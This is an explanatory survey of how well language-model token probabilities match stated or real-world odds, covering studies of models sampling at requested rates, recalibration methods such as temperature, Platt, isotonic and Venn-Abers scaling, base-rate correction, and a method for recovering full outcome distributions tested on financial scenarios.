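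GPT-4o-mini gave purple a probability of 0.998 when there were 98 white marbles and 51 purple ones. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where Lovering works, reports that this depended on the order in which the colours were listed. In 100 problems that listed purple first, GPT-4o-mini gave purple nearly all the probability every time. When white came first, it favoured the larger group in 99 of 100 problems. Llama-3.1-8B tended to choose the second option listed.

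Averaging a model's probabilities over both orders of the options removes a preference for a position, but it doesn't make the result match the odds in the prompt. A model that always picks the first option will give each option an average probability of 0.5 whatever the counts are, and a model that always picks the larger group will give that group an average probability of 1.

Base models also tended to do worse when one of the two numbers was much more common in ordinary text than the other. Lovering and colleagues reworded the problems with 500 new introductions and 500 new templates for three of the tuned models, and the models' scores barely changed.

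Kensho later tested several newer models on 10,000 new problems each. GPT-5.2 always favoured the larger group, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first option. None of the newer models had a lower average error than GPT-4o.

### Certain of a valid answer

Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used prompts that relied on well-known odds without stating them. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten short requests, such as to flip a coin, roll a die or pick a card. They collected five replies to each request and recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer. They then repeated the requests with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added.

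Every answer was a possible outcome, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both answered "heads" for every coin flip, with a probability of at least 0.998 even when the prompt called the coin fair. Both also answered "four" for every die roll. GPT-4.1 gave four a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. Adding "fair" raised DeepSeek-Chat's probability from 0.30 to 0.59, further from the correct 0.17. When told to pick a card uniformly at random, DeepSeek-Chat chose the seven of hearts with a probability of 0.994 instead of the correct 1/52, or about 0.019.

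In conversation, both models gave the correct odds. Toney and Wails suggest measuring whether answers are valid separately from how closely their probabilities match the odds. In the terms used for outcome maps, the models had a matched mass close to 1 but split it wrongly among the outcomes. A high matched mass is therefore not evidence that the probabilities within it are right.

### Models told to answer at a set rate

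A request to flip a coin is ambiguous, because "heads" is a good reply. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, removed the ambiguity by telling eight models to answer "1" with a particular probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate requests for each probability. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" twice. All eight models switched from almost always answering "0" to almost always answering "1" as the requested probability passed 50%.

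When the requested rate was exactly 50%, the models favoured particular words. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, averaged over both orders. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the requested rate for "sun" to 49%, it never chose "sun", and the same happened with the other ten word pairs they tried. With purple and white marbles, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini's preference for one colour overrode a large difference in the counts. The influence of the odds thus varies with the model, and perhaps with whether the prompt gives a percentage or two counts.

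Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest value allowed, made essentially no difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, help to explain why. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 requests. On some of their tasks, the gap between the scores of the top two answers was more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of

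$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 16.5$$

while OpenAI allows no more than 2. At that setting, the odds in favour of the top answer are still about 1,100 to 1.

GPT-4o used the percentages in the prompt, since its answer changed from A to B when Jang and colleagues swapped them. When they asked it to answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half, it never answered 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it always answered 1.

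Models from late 2025 did little better. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model 1,000 times for a single random number from each of 15 distributions, and ten of the models failed a statistical test on all 15. A test on 1,000 answers can detect small errors, but many of these errors were large. On a task where the answer should have been 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, one model passed, but eight were off by 0.27 to 0.32, about as much as a model that always answers 1 would be.

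Asking for many answers in one reply brings the overall rate closer to the target, because the model can compensate for its earlier choices. When Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 numbers at once, no model was off by more than 0.16 on the 70% task. The answers aren't independent, though. Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers at a time, each with a 15% chance of being "1", and most models nearly always gave exactly one "1". Ten independent draws would contain exactly one about 35% of the time.

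Jang and colleagues also compared base and tuned models on five tasks of this kind. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and requested rates. When there are two possible answers, this equals the error in either answer's rate. The three base models had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, and their instruction-tuned versions had average errors of 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of its training, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

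Training on example answers already did harm here, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B trained on such answers was still fairly well calibrated about trivia and mathematics. The two results are compatible because example answers usually show one good reply to each question. A model can learn from them how often its best reply is right without learning to divide its replies between two acceptable ones.

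### What the prompt asks for

Lovering and colleagues argue that when a context implies a probability, the next-token probabilities should match it. They give the example of a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. No single user would notice a problem, but the other restaurants would lose customers.

Wagner and Abend's distinction between responses and events implies a different standard, under which a model that has to guess the marble's colour should always answer "red", the likelier colour, even if it is only slightly likelier. The same applies to the unseen coin. Wagner and Abend say researchers make "a category error" when they treat a model's probabilities exceeding its chance of being right as a calibration failure.

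Both standards can be correct, because they apply to different prompts. For the bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, an ideal model would respond as follows:

| Prompt | Ideal response |
|---|---|
| A story that stops just before the colour | "Red" has a probability of 0.503, if writers report such draws faithfully |
| "Guess the colour" | "Red" has a probability of 1 |
| "Say red with probability 99/197, otherwise blue" | "Red" has a probability of 0.503 |
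| "What is the probability of red?" | The model writes 0.503, and can be certain of that answer |

Lovering and colleagues gave base models unfinished sentences, which are requests of the first kind. They gave the tuned models the same sentences with an instruction to produce tokens whose probabilities match the numbers, and in some versions they also told the model that it was "perfectly calibrated". This request is much closer to the third kind, so the argument about best guesses doesn't excuse the tuned models' scores. The argument applies even less to the requests by Yang and Zhang and by Jang and colleagues, which state the rate outright. It would excuse GPT-5.2 for always choosing the larger group if someone had asked it only for a guess.

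For a prompt such as "choose a random number", Wagner and Abend suggest that the model report the distribution directly, so that nobody has to rely on its token probabilities. They don't claim that a constant answer satisfies such a request. They therefore disagree with Lovering and colleagues mostly about whether token probabilities are worth correcting. Fine-tuning can correct many of them, at least when the prompt states the distribution.

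Some errors, such as GPT-4o-mini's choice of purple, are both bad guesses and bad matches to the odds. Another comes from *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), in which a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. When asked to identify the distribution in prompts like this one, the same model was right at least 90% of the time for most types of distribution.

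### Knowing the odds without answering at that rate

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the requested distributions instead of sampling from them, its average error fell to 0.03. The error was at least 0.43 for all eight ways they tried of asking for one sample at a time. The prompt already contained the percentages, so the model could copy them into its description, which makes this comparison weaker than it looks.

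Yang and Zhang gave five models a problem in which they had to work out how often to give each answer. A fragment of genetic sequence matches two genes equally well, and earlier fragments have matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. The model must assign the new fragment to one gene so that the final totals reflect the true activity of both. The models correctly worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost always answered B.

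*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the problem to generating random numbers rather than choosing the distribution. But when a model answers with one token, the sampling software supplies the randomness. The network only has to produce scores with the right gap between them, and training that rewards the single best answer doesn't reward getting that gap right.

If a model can calculate that the chance of red is 99/197 but still gives the token "red" a probability of 99.7%, the token probability doesn't express the chance it can calculate. Likewise, a doctor who sees a probability of 0.997 for "urgent" can't tell from that number whether the model's estimate of the patient's risk is 99%, or is 51% and "urgent" was only the likelier answer.

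Running code can let a model produce outcomes at the right frequencies, but it doesn't make the probability of the answer token match the odds. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right frequencies when explicitly asked to generate the answers with code. The answer token then repeats a result already in the text, as it does after written reasoning, so its probability should be close to 1 whichever colour came up.

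## Recalibrating probabilities on cases with known outcomes

A hospital with good records can run the model on old notes, pick out the patients who received a probability of about 0.997 for "urgent", and count how many of them moved to intensive care or died within 24 hours. If 60% did, the hospital can report 0.6 the next time the model gives 0.997. Recalibration extends this to every probability the model might give by fitting a function to cases with known outcomes and applying it to the model's probabilities on new cases. This doesn't change the model, so anyone who can see its probabilities can recalibrate them.

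A simple function needs few known cases but can correct only simple errors, while a flexible one can fit almost any pattern, including those due to chance.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling uses the softmax temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the cases with known outcomes. Someone who has the probabilities but not the scores can get the same result by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the resulting values to add up to one. With two outcomes, this raises the odds to the power $1/T$. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9, so at $T=2$ the odds become 3 and the probability becomes 0.75.

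A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. But 0.5 stays at 0.5 at every temperature, so the method can't correct probabilities that are too high across the whole range. The diabetes system *DIASENTINEL* gave patients an average probability of 0.213, though only about 6% of them developed the disease. A temperature of 0.47 would lower a probability of 0.213 to 0.06, but it would also raise one of 0.60 to 0.70.

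Platt scaling adds a second number. It is a logistic regression on the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The slope $a$ stretches or shrinks the probabilities, as $1/T$ does, and $b$ shifts them all in the same direction. With $a=1$ and $b=-1.44$, the 0.213 becomes 0.06 and the 0.60 becomes 0.26.

John Platt designed the method for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a safeguard for small samples, which replaces the target of 1 for positive cases with $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$, where $N_+$ is the number of positive cases. With eight positive cases, the target is 0.9. Without this safeguard, the fit would push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 if the scores happened to separate those few cases perfectly from the negative ones.

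*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Platt scaling on the log odds was among the three best methods for problems with two possible outcomes. Applying the same formula to the probabilities themselves made the forecasts of older tabular models worse. The benchmark includes no language models, so its rankings are only a guide for them. Platt scaling also can't correct an error that changes direction more than once, such as probabilities that are too high near 0.3, too low near 0.6 and too high again near 0.9.

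### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher probability from the model never means a lower risk. The user sorts the known cases from lowest to highest model probability and records each outcome as 0 or 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm averages neighbouring values until the sequence never decreases. For example, the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The resulting step function can approximate any rising curve.

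In this example, the method gives a probability of 1 based on two patients. If a third patient with a similar score stays well, the log loss is infinite. The steps can also discard information, because every patient on the same step gets the same probability. Berta and colleagues found that step-shaped corrections did well on calibration error but often worsened the Brier score.

Venn-Abers prediction deals with the problem of false certainty. For each new patient, it fits the isotonic regression twice, once with the patient added to the known cases as a negative and once as a positive. This gives two probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$. Suppose nine past patients had exactly the new patient's score, six of them deteriorated, and the algorithm doesn't merge them with their neighbours. Then $p_0 = 6/10$ and $p_1 = 7/10$. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for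 Binary Question Answering*, combine the two with a formula that limits the worst-case log loss:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = \frac{0.7}{1.1} = 0.64$$

If all nine had deteriorated, the result would be 0.91 instead of 1. A wide gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ is also a sign that there are few comparable cases.

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) proves that these predictors are perfectly calibrated if all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee applies to whichever of the two probabilities corresponds to the true outcome, which is unknown at the time of the forecast. The guarantee does not hold if new patients differ systematically from old ones.

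Giovannotti and Gammerman tested Venn-Abers prediction on Llama 2 7B with 12,697 yes-or-no questions about short passages, using a fifth of them as known cases. For temperature scaling, the best temperature was about 1.8 when they took the probability of "Yes" from the whole vocabulary, and about 33 when they renormalised over "Yes" and "No". No temperature calibrated the whole-vocabulary probabilities when the tokens had no leading space. Venn-Abers prediction had a low calibration error in all these settings, except at temperatures below 1. But in Berta and colleagues' benchmark, it barely improved on uncorrected probabilities for tabular data with two outcomes.

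### How many known cases are enough

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how many labelled questions recalibration needs for Laya, a model that gives a probability to each option in a list supplied by the user. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, and fitted a separate correction for each group. Temperature scaling got close to its best result with ten labelled questions per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a similar error, and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error.

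Recalibration depends less on the total number of cases than on how many of them show the model being wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that 50 questions often gave large improvements, but that more were needed when the questions were easy. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 35% of the problems in GSMHard, a harder version of the GSM8K arithmetic set, so 50 random problems include about 32 mistakes. Qwen3-4B correctly answered 94% of GSM8K, so 50 problems include about three. Rare events present the same difficulty. On a ward where 2% of patients deteriorate, 50 patient records include, on average, one patient who deteriorated.

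### Rescaling before or after grouping

When an outcome can be worded in several ways, a temperature can be applied before or after adding the wordings' probabilities, and the results can differ. Suppose "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" each have a probability of 0.3 and "routine follow-up" has 0.4, treating each phrase as a single token. The first two both mean the case is urgent, so that outcome has a total probability of 0.6. Applying $T=0.5$ to the phrases squares their probabilities to 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16 before normalization, which gives the urgent outcome 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or 0.53. Adding first and then applying the same temperature gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, so a temperature fitted for one order is wrong for the other.

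In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature to rescale the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, then sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The single temperature generally did better than both a version of Platt scaling with two numbers for every token in the vocabulary and a small network that chose a new temperature for each position. Lamb and colleagues argue that flexible methods lower the log loss by fitting filler words, which don't affect what an answer means.

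Rescaling before grouping can also improve discrimination, because it changes which answers the model writes and how they divide into groups. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the AUROC of semantic entropy for separating Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones rose from 0.57 at a temperature of 1 to 0.78 at the fitted temperature. On the trivia questions it rose from 0.77 to 0.85, but a fixed temperature of 0.5 gave 0.83. Rescaling before grouping requires control over the sampling temperature, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer. Rescaling after grouping requires only the probabilities of the outcomes, though with three or more outcomes the correction may have to use all the probabilities together.

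### Corrections without known outcomes

Models often prefer certain answer words whatever the question is. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, measures this preference by replacing the patient's note with an empty text such as "N/A" and recording the probability of each answer. It then divides the probabilities for real patients by these values and rescales them. Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 after the empty note, and gives "yes" 0.8 for a real patient. The corrected probability is

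$$\frac{0.8/0.7}{0.8/0.7 + 0.2/0.3} = 0.63$$

Batch calibration (2023) instead divides the model's probabilities by their average over a batch of real notes. Neither method requires knowing the patients' outcomes.

Both methods make the outcomes equally likely for a patient whose note doesn't change the model's baseline probabilities. In the example, a real note that gives "yes" 0.7 ends up at 0.5, which is right only if half of such patients deteriorate. Batch calibration can also make good probabilities worse. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a ward where 10% of patients deteriorate, so its probabilities of "yes" average 0.1. Dividing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by their averages, 0.1 and 0.9, makes the two equal for a patient whose correct probability is 0.1, so that patient ends up at 0.5. We can't tell from the notes alone whether a high average comes from the model's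 preference for the word "yes" or from a ward where many patients deteriorate.

The ratios for surface-form competition had the same problem, because they also divided out how common an answer was. The missing base rate has to come from elsewhere, such as the hospital's statistics. If 10% of patients deteriorate, multiplying the odds corresponding to 0.63 by 1/9 gives a probability of 0.16. This calculation assumes that the ratio is a sound measure of the evidence, which can only be confirmed on cases with known outcomes.

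*LAVA* (2025) determines causes of death from interviews. GPT-5 lists up to five likely causes, and each gets a fixed weight based on its rank and on whether the model's confidence is high, medium or low. The system divides the remaining probability among the other causes in proportion to how common they were in a set of labelled deaths.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Developers often fit a correction on a sample in which half the cases are positive, because rare events would otherwise supply too few examples. If the real share is different, the odds need to change by the ratio of the two base-rate odds. Let $\pi$ be the share of positive cases in the sample and $\pi'$ the share where the hospital will use the model:

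$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A probability of 0.8 from a balanced sample has odds of 4. Where only 10% of cases are positive, the base-rate odds are 1/9 instead of 1, so the odds fall to 4/9 and the probability to 0.31. In Platt scaling, this correction lowers $b$ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and leaves the slope unchanged.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the evidence is distributed the same way in both places among patients who deteriorate, and likewise among those who don't. Two wards that differ only in how many patients are seriously ill meet this condition. A specialist hospital may not, because the obvious sepsis cases have already received treatment elsewhere and the ones it sees have less typical symptoms. It would then need to recalibrate the probabilities on its own cases with known outcomes.

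### What recalibration cannot add

The only information a recalibration function receives about a patient is the model's probability. Suppose half of the patients at 0.7 have a true risk of 0.9 and the other half have 0.5. The function must give them all the same number, and the best choice is 0.7. Berta and colleagues explain that a proper scoring rule combines calibration error with the error from failing to separate such cases. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error, and it can increase the other error by giving the same probability to cases that used to have different ones. They therefore judge a correction by how much it improves the Brier score on new cases.

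The hospital study by Gao and colleagues is an extreme case, because the answer tokens gave all 660 patients a probability between 0.323 and 0.337 and ranked them no better than chance (the 95% confidence interval for the mean AUROC ran from 0.478 to 0.519). The table covers all three diagnoses:

| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the diagnosis | 43% | 16% | 11% |
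| Gap between that share and 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| ECE, Mistral answer tokens | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| ECE, Llama answer tokens | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ECE, classifier trained on the records | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The calibration errors of the answer tokens roughly follow the second row, so they mostly reflect how common each diagnosis was. Sepsis had the lowest error because its share of cases was closest to a third.

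If the probabilities are unrelated to who has sepsis, 43% of patients have it whether their probability is 0.323 or 0.337. The best correction gives everyone 0.43, which Platt scaling would do with a slope of zero and $b = -0.28$. The calibration error would nearly disappear, but the Brier score would improve only from about 0.255 to 0.245, and the corrected probabilities would not help a doctor decide which patients to examine first.

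The networks contained more information than their answer tokens did. Gao and colleagues also extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes as it reads a text, from each model's last layer. They trained a standard classifier to predict the physicians' diagnoses from these embeddings. For sepsis, its AUROC (0.71 with Mistral's embeddings) was nearly as high as that of the same type of classifier trained on the vital signs and laboratory results. The ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 across the three diagnoses.

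This classifier is a separate forecaster from the language model, because it learned from labelled patients which features of the embeddings go with each diagnosis. Its performance shows that the embeddings retained usable information from the laboratory results, but not that the language model could estimate the risk by itself. The classifier trained on the original records was still better overall and needed no language model. Both language models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may include more of this information in their answers. The probabilities that the models wrote as percentages were no more useful for these patients.

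The probability of the answer token is much more informative on examination questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing examinations. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.87. For GPT-4o, 98% of answers with a probability above the best threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below it. Most of the models were overconfident, but recalibration can correct that because their probabilities already rank the answers usefully.

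### Using a correction somewhere else

A correction is fitted to the behavior of one version of a model with one prompt and one outcome map on one population. In the triage example, the same answers gave "urgent" a probability of 0.632 or 0.706 depending on the map, so a function fitted to one map's probabilities receives the wrong input from the other. Small changes to the prompt can also affect calibration. When Gao and colleagues added each patient's sex to the note, Mistral's calibration error for sepsis rose from 0.07 to 0.13.

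*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* measured the effect of moving a correction between models and between sets of arithmetic problems. These are the calibration errors of Llama-3.1-8B, using the average probability of its final answer tokens:

| Correction fitted on | GSM8K, temperature | GSM8K, isotonic | GSMHard, temperature | GSMHard, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
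| Llama, same problem set | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama, the other problem set | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.539 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-4B, same problem set | 0.824 | 0.624 | 0.304 | 0.095 |

A correction fitted on the hard problems more than doubled the error on the easy ones, because it lowered confidence to match a high rate of mistakes. The temperature fitted on Qwen raised Llama's error on GSM8K far more, to 0.824. That equals Llama's accuracy there, as would happen if the correction had pushed nearly every confidence to zero. Confidences that low produce less error on GSMHard, where Llama is usually wrong, so the improvement there isn't good evidence that the correction works for Llama.

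Similar failures occur with real events. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) fitted corrections to numerical forecasts that Qwen3-32B had written for questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. On later questions from the same platforms, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.079, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.040. On 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi, the same corrections raised the error from 0.097 to 0.148 and 0.141, respectively. The AUROC hardly changed in either test. The model's uncorrected forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 61% of the Kalshi questions, compared with 80% on the first two platforms, so the Kalshi questions were probably harder or had a different base rate.

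Dai and colleagues also trained a small language model to correct forecasts. Its input includes the question as well as the original forecast, so it can correct forecasts of 0.7 on two questions differently, which makes it partly a forecaster itself. They trained it on human forecasts as well as outcomes, and it reduced the error on Kalshi to 0.059.

Other learned corrections also transfer to some extent. The method in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) lowered the calibration error by an average of 13.9 percentage points when its known cases came from a different set of questions. The gains were smaller when one of the sets was PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes a calibrator trained on three models and ten tasks that reduced the error on new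 models and tasks. It still needs some known cases because it compares the model's predictions with the correct labels of examples in the prompt.

Further training can make a model's correction out of date. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a calibrator moved between training stages of one model had an error of 0.092 to 0.119, but the benefits were less consistent on some models trained by a different method. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no stable improvement when classifiers trained on a network's internal states were moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. A hospital that changes its model will therefore probably need to refit the correction, and it can reuse its old patient records as long as those patients still resemble its new ones.

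### Errors that cancel in the average

If a model gives every patient on a ward a 0.3 probability of deteriorating, and 30% do, it is perfectly calibrated on the ward as a whole. But if half the patients are elderly and 50% of them deteriorate, compared with 10% of the younger ones, the forecast is too low for the elderly patients and too high for the younger ones. Recalibrating from the forecast alone can't correct this, because every patient would still get the same probability. The hospital has to recalibrate each group separately or include age as an input to the recalibration.

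Khan and Misri found errors of this kind in Laya, though their groups were types of questions, not people. On 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by another language model, the overall calibration error was 0.073, but the average error across the groups was 0.143. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options, with an average confidence of 94.7% and an accuracy of 72%. It was underconfident on questions with three to five options, with an average confidence of 63.3% and an accuracy of 69%. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure.

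Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall error to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature to each group reduced the average error across groups to 0.073. When Khan and Misri tested this method on whole sets of questions that they had left out of the fitting, the average error was 0.099.

Calibration is hard to check in small groups. In Khan and Misri's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated model could have a calibration error of about 0.20 by chance in their group of 25 questions, compared with 0.05 in the group of 681. If a hospital has only 25 records for patients with a rare condition, a calibration error of 0.15 on those records could be due to chance, and even an error of 0.05 wouldn't show that the model is safe to use.

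## Recovering a full distribution over outcomes from phrase probabilities

Platt scaling corrects one probability, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home, keep them on the ward or move them to intensive care needs three. Knowing only the most likely outcome isn't enough. If one patient has probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for these outcomes and another has 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, going home is the likeliest outcome for both, but the first patient is almost as likely to need the ward.

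*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) treats recovering a full distribution as an inverse problem, which means inferring a cause from its observed effect. Here the cause is the reference posterior, the probability of each outcome given the evidence, computed from a model of the situation that doesn't involve the language model. The effect is the set of phrase probabilities that the language model produces from a prompt containing the same evidence, after an outcome map has grouped them. Unlike the reference posterior, these probabilities depend on how the prompt is worded. With enough cases where both are known, a researcher can fit a function that maps the phrase probabilities back to the posterior.

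The fitted function doesn't receive the evidence. If it did, it could predict the posterior directly from the evidence, and a good result wouldn't show that the phrase probabilities contained the necessary information.

### Log ratios and the fitted map

Probabilities are awkward to correct directly, because a correction might push one below zero or make the total differ from one. Dixon avoids this by working with log ratios. With three outcomes, two numbers describe the whole distribution:

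$$\ell_1 = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_3}, \qquad \ell_2 = \ln\frac{p_2}{p_3}$$

For the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the log-ratios of the first two probabilities to the third are ln 6 and ln 3. To recover the distribution, we exponentiate them to get 6 and 3, include a 1 for the third outcome, and divide all three numbers by their sum, 10. Any two real numbers convert back to a valid distribution, so a correction can change the log-ratios freely.

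Let $\ell$ be the pair of log ratios for the reference posterior and $\lambda$ the pair for the phrase probabilities. Dixon assumes that they have an approximately affine relationship, which means a straight-line relationship with a shift:

$$\lambda \approx B\ell + b$$

The matrix $B$ contains four slopes because each phrase log ratio may depend on both reference log ratios. The vector $b$ contains two shifts. The correction has the same form but maps phrase log ratios to reference log ratios. With only two outcomes, it would have one slope and one shift, as Platt scaling does.

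In this invented example, the shifts are zero and the phrase log ratios are exactly double the reference log ratios:

| | Goes home | Stays on the ward | Intensive care | $\ln(p_1/p_3)$ | $\ln(p_2/p_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Phrase probabilities | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3.58 | 2.20 |

A slope above 1 means the phrase odds exaggerate the true odds. Here the model overstates the probability of the most likely outcome and understates the risk of intensive care by a factor of nearly five. If the exaggeration is consistent, halving both log ratios recovers the posterior exactly.

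### Why different posteriors must stay distinguishable

A slope near zero is a more serious problem because the correction then magnifies small errors in the phrase probability. Suppose there are two outcomes and the phrase probability of "urgent" rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If the slope is 1, the recovered probability rises by the same amount. If the slope is 0.05, the correction multiplies the change in log odds by 20, and the recovered probability rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

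Sometimes phrase probabilities don't contain the information needed to recover a distribution over outcomes. Dixon gives the example of phrase probabilities that depend on the strength of the evidence but not on its direction. The model would then assign the same phrase probabilities to a patient with a 69% chance of needing urgent care and a patient with a 31% chance. No correction could distinguish the two patients, however many cases with known outcomes it had learned from. Distinguishing them would require a different prompt or a different set of phrases.

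To state the requirement precisely, let $h$ be the function from reference log ratios to expected phrase log ratios. Different posteriors stay distinguishable if there is a number $c > 0$ such that, for every pair of posteriors,

$$\|h(\ell) - h(\ell')\| \geq c\,\|\ell - \ell'\|$$

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose the observed phrase log ratios differ from their expected values by at most $d$, and the researcher chooses the posterior $\hat\ell$ whose expected phrase log ratios are closest to the observed ones. Then the distance from the true posterior satisfies

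$$\|\hat\ell - \ell\| \leq \frac{2d}{c}$$

The true posterior's expected log ratios are within $d$ of the observed ones. The chosen posterior's expected log ratios are at least as close, so the two sets differ by at most $2d$. The distance between the posteriors is therefore at most $2d/c$. With $d = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.20. For two outcomes and a true probability of 0.60, that would keep the estimate between about 0.55 and 0.65.

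Dixon checked this dependence in simulations with known correct answers. Reducing the weakest slope from 1.129 to 0.290 raised the typical error in the recovered log ratios from 0.165 to 0.503, with the same number of sampled answers.

Hidden probabilities widen the range of possible answers in a similar way. Suppose a service reveals probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 for two of four outcomes, but only the total of 0.20 for the other two. The full distribution could be (0.55, 0.25, 0.20, 0), (0.55, 0.25, 0, 0.20) or anything between them. Dixon recommends keeping every posterior compatible with the record. If the inverse magnifies differences by at most a factor $C$ and the hidden probability is $m$, this set is at most $2Cm$ wide. With $C = 1.5$ and $m = 0.20$, the width is at most 0.60 on the log-ratio scale. In simulations, the set always contained the right answer, but it grew as the hidden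 probability increased.

### The controlled experiment

To test the method with real language models, Dixon wrote 520 financial scenarios with three possible market regimes: favourable, weakening or mixed, and severe stress. Each scenario described company earnings, credit spreads, funding conditions, economic activity and market volatility. A program computed the exact reference posterior from a prior probability for each regime and a model of how the evidence depends on the regime.

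Dixon gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini the prior, the evidence and a verbal definition of each regime, then told each model to return one of three codes. He recorded the probability of each code five times per scenario. For each model, he used 240 scenarios to fit the correction, 80 to choose its specification, 100 to measure the uncertainty of its estimates, and 100 as a final test.

The main measure of error was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the estimate $p$ and the reference posterior $q$:

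$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac12\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

It is zero for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that have no outcomes in common. Dixon reports these results for the 100 test scenarios:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error before correction | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Mean error after correction | 0.039 | 0.037 |
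| Most likely regime correct, before | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Most likely regime correct, after | 80.8% | 79.8% |

The correction removed more than three quarters of the error for both models, but the remaining error was substantial. With two outcomes, a divergence of 0.04 is about the difference between probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36.

In one test scenario, earnings were strong, credit spreads were tight and the economy was expanding, but funding conditions were only normal and volatility was elevated. GPT-4.1-mini gave the favourable regime a probability of 0.026, the mixed regime 0.974 and severe stress 0.00001. The correction changed these to 0.805, 0.194 and 0.0007, compared with a reference posterior of 0.941, 0.059 and 0.0001. Dixon points out that normal funding and elevated volatility are both in the definition of the mixed regime, so the model may have matched those words instead of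 combining all five pieces of evidence.

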